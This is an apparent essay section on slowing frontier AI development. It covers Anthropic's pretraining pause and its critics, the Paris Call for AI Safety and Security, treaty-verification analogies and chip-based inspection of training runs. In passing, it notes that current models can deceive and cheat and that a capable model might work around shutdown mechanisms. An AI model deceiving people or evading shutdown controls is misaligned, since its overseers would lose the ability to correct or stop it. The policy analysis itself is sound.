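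Other critics were blunter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says the driver needs to stop, not slow down a little. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate today's AI from the most dangerous kind. At 14 days per generation, Anthropic's experiment would delay the most dangerous kind by at most 12 weeks.

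Amodei defends staying in the race as a way to improve it. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and admits that it works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the field by leading. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's rivals respond both by copying its safety practices and by racing toward superintelligence. He thinks those practices are inadequate, which would make this a bad trade.

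People worried about AI risk also disagree about what to aim for. Amodei thinks a pause would be neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate with China during the pause, and resume only if China seems determined to race regardless. They fear much the same disaster but rank the danger of losing to China differently.

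### The Paris Call

Governments have begun work on a shared agreement. On November 9, 2026, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as the first signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine companies and nine countries, adding Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone.

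Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions. A slowdown looks easier to arrange than cutting the world's carbon emissions because it needs the cooperation of fairly few parties, mainly a handful of American and Chinese companies and their two governments. But these absences matter because any one of those parties could defeat a slowdown by continuing to race.

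The signatories did not promise to slow down. Developers agreed to disclose the known risks of their models, to build ways to shut down the models they operate, and to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration also commits its signatories to share information and set up early warning systems for serious incidents, building on existing reporting arrangements. But it sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

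Weak agreements sometimes lead to strong ones. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer required no cuts in any chemical, but two years later governments agreed on binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. A few large companies made most of the chemicals responsible, much as a few companies build the most advanced AI. But the chemical companies could develop substitutes and sell them to the same customers, while a company or country that gives up the lead in AI has no similar substitute to sell.

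### Checking that others keep their word

Even if AI risk is a societal problem, the ozone example suggests that better technology can make a political problem easier to solve. For example, a reliable way to confirm that rivals have slowed down would give companies less reason to race if they are racing only because they expect others to.

Outsiders can currently check very little. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked how anyone could know that Anthropic's delay was real, since the company might just have finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages anyway. Amodei proposes to address such doubts by having outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, as bank supervisors do in some countries. These evaluators could probably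 tell a real delay from a gap in the schedule, but only at companies that let them in. Amodei expects checking on authoritarian states to be much harder.

Nuclear testing shows how much technology can help with this. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Scientists could not always tell a small underground test from a distant earthquake, and the governments could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered at most three. By 1996 seismology had improved a lot, and negotiators finished a treaty banning all tests, with a worldwide network of sensors to detect them. The network has detected all six of North Korea's tests, but the treaty has never taken effect because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it.

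Something similar may be possible for AI, because training an advanced model takes a huge number of specialized chips. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and repeat short stretches of the training to check whether the recorded steps lead from one snapshot to the next.

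Inspectors would not need to look at many chips. If a country is secretly using 1 percent of its AI chips for a forbidden run, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

However, inspectors can only sample chips on their list, so they would miss a secret data center. Manufacturers would have to build the snapshot feature into the chips, and governments would have to admit the inspectors. As training methods improve, a cheater would need fewer chips.

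Some limits in an agreement are also easier to check than others. Amodei wants governments to be able to block models whose safety measures have not kept up with their abilities. Lifland and his colleagues prefer a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. A cap is easier to check because inspectors can measure computing power, while experts may disagree about whether a model's safety measures are good enough.

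The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said that the world lacks both the technical and the governance tools to control the pace of AI, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. The technical half suits a well-funded program with a deadline, because engineers can test a verification system by trying to fool it. Like the technical fixes Weinberg hoped for, a working system would give negotiators an option they don't have now, but they would still have to want an agreement, as the fate of the 1996 treaty shows.

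### The engineering task inside the societal problem

A second reply is that most AI policies depend on someone being able to do the engineering. Developers who signed the Paris Call promised ways to shut down their models, but these will do little good if a very capable model can work around them. A government that wants to block dangerous models must be able to tell which ones are dangerous, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is currently too weak to avoid disputed judgment calls. Even Gabriel and Keeling's fair process would achieve nothing if developers could not make a system follow the resulting principles.

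Großmann accepts a good deal of this. He calls alignment an important form of risk control and wants it to complement political measures, but he worries that people will treat it as a substitute for them. Andrus and colleagues give some reason to think this can happen. They studied three fields of AI research, including AI safety and fairness, and found that each claims authority over a social problem by presenting it as one that technical methods can handle. In 2021 they judged that AI safety researchers considered society mainly when humanity's survival was at stake. A program that defines its task as alignment could likewise leave the problems of loan applicants and displaced workers to others.

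The two kinds of work also compete for time. Amodei thinks that calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the delay. He compares studying the alignment of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland and his colleagues expect the work to take many years.

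This disagreement about engineering largely determines how much politics each side thinks is necessary. If a delay of a year or two is enough, the leading American companies might be able to slow down together, with their government's help, and stay ahead of China. Lifland and his colleagues think the American lead is far too short for the delay they have in mind, so their plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call.
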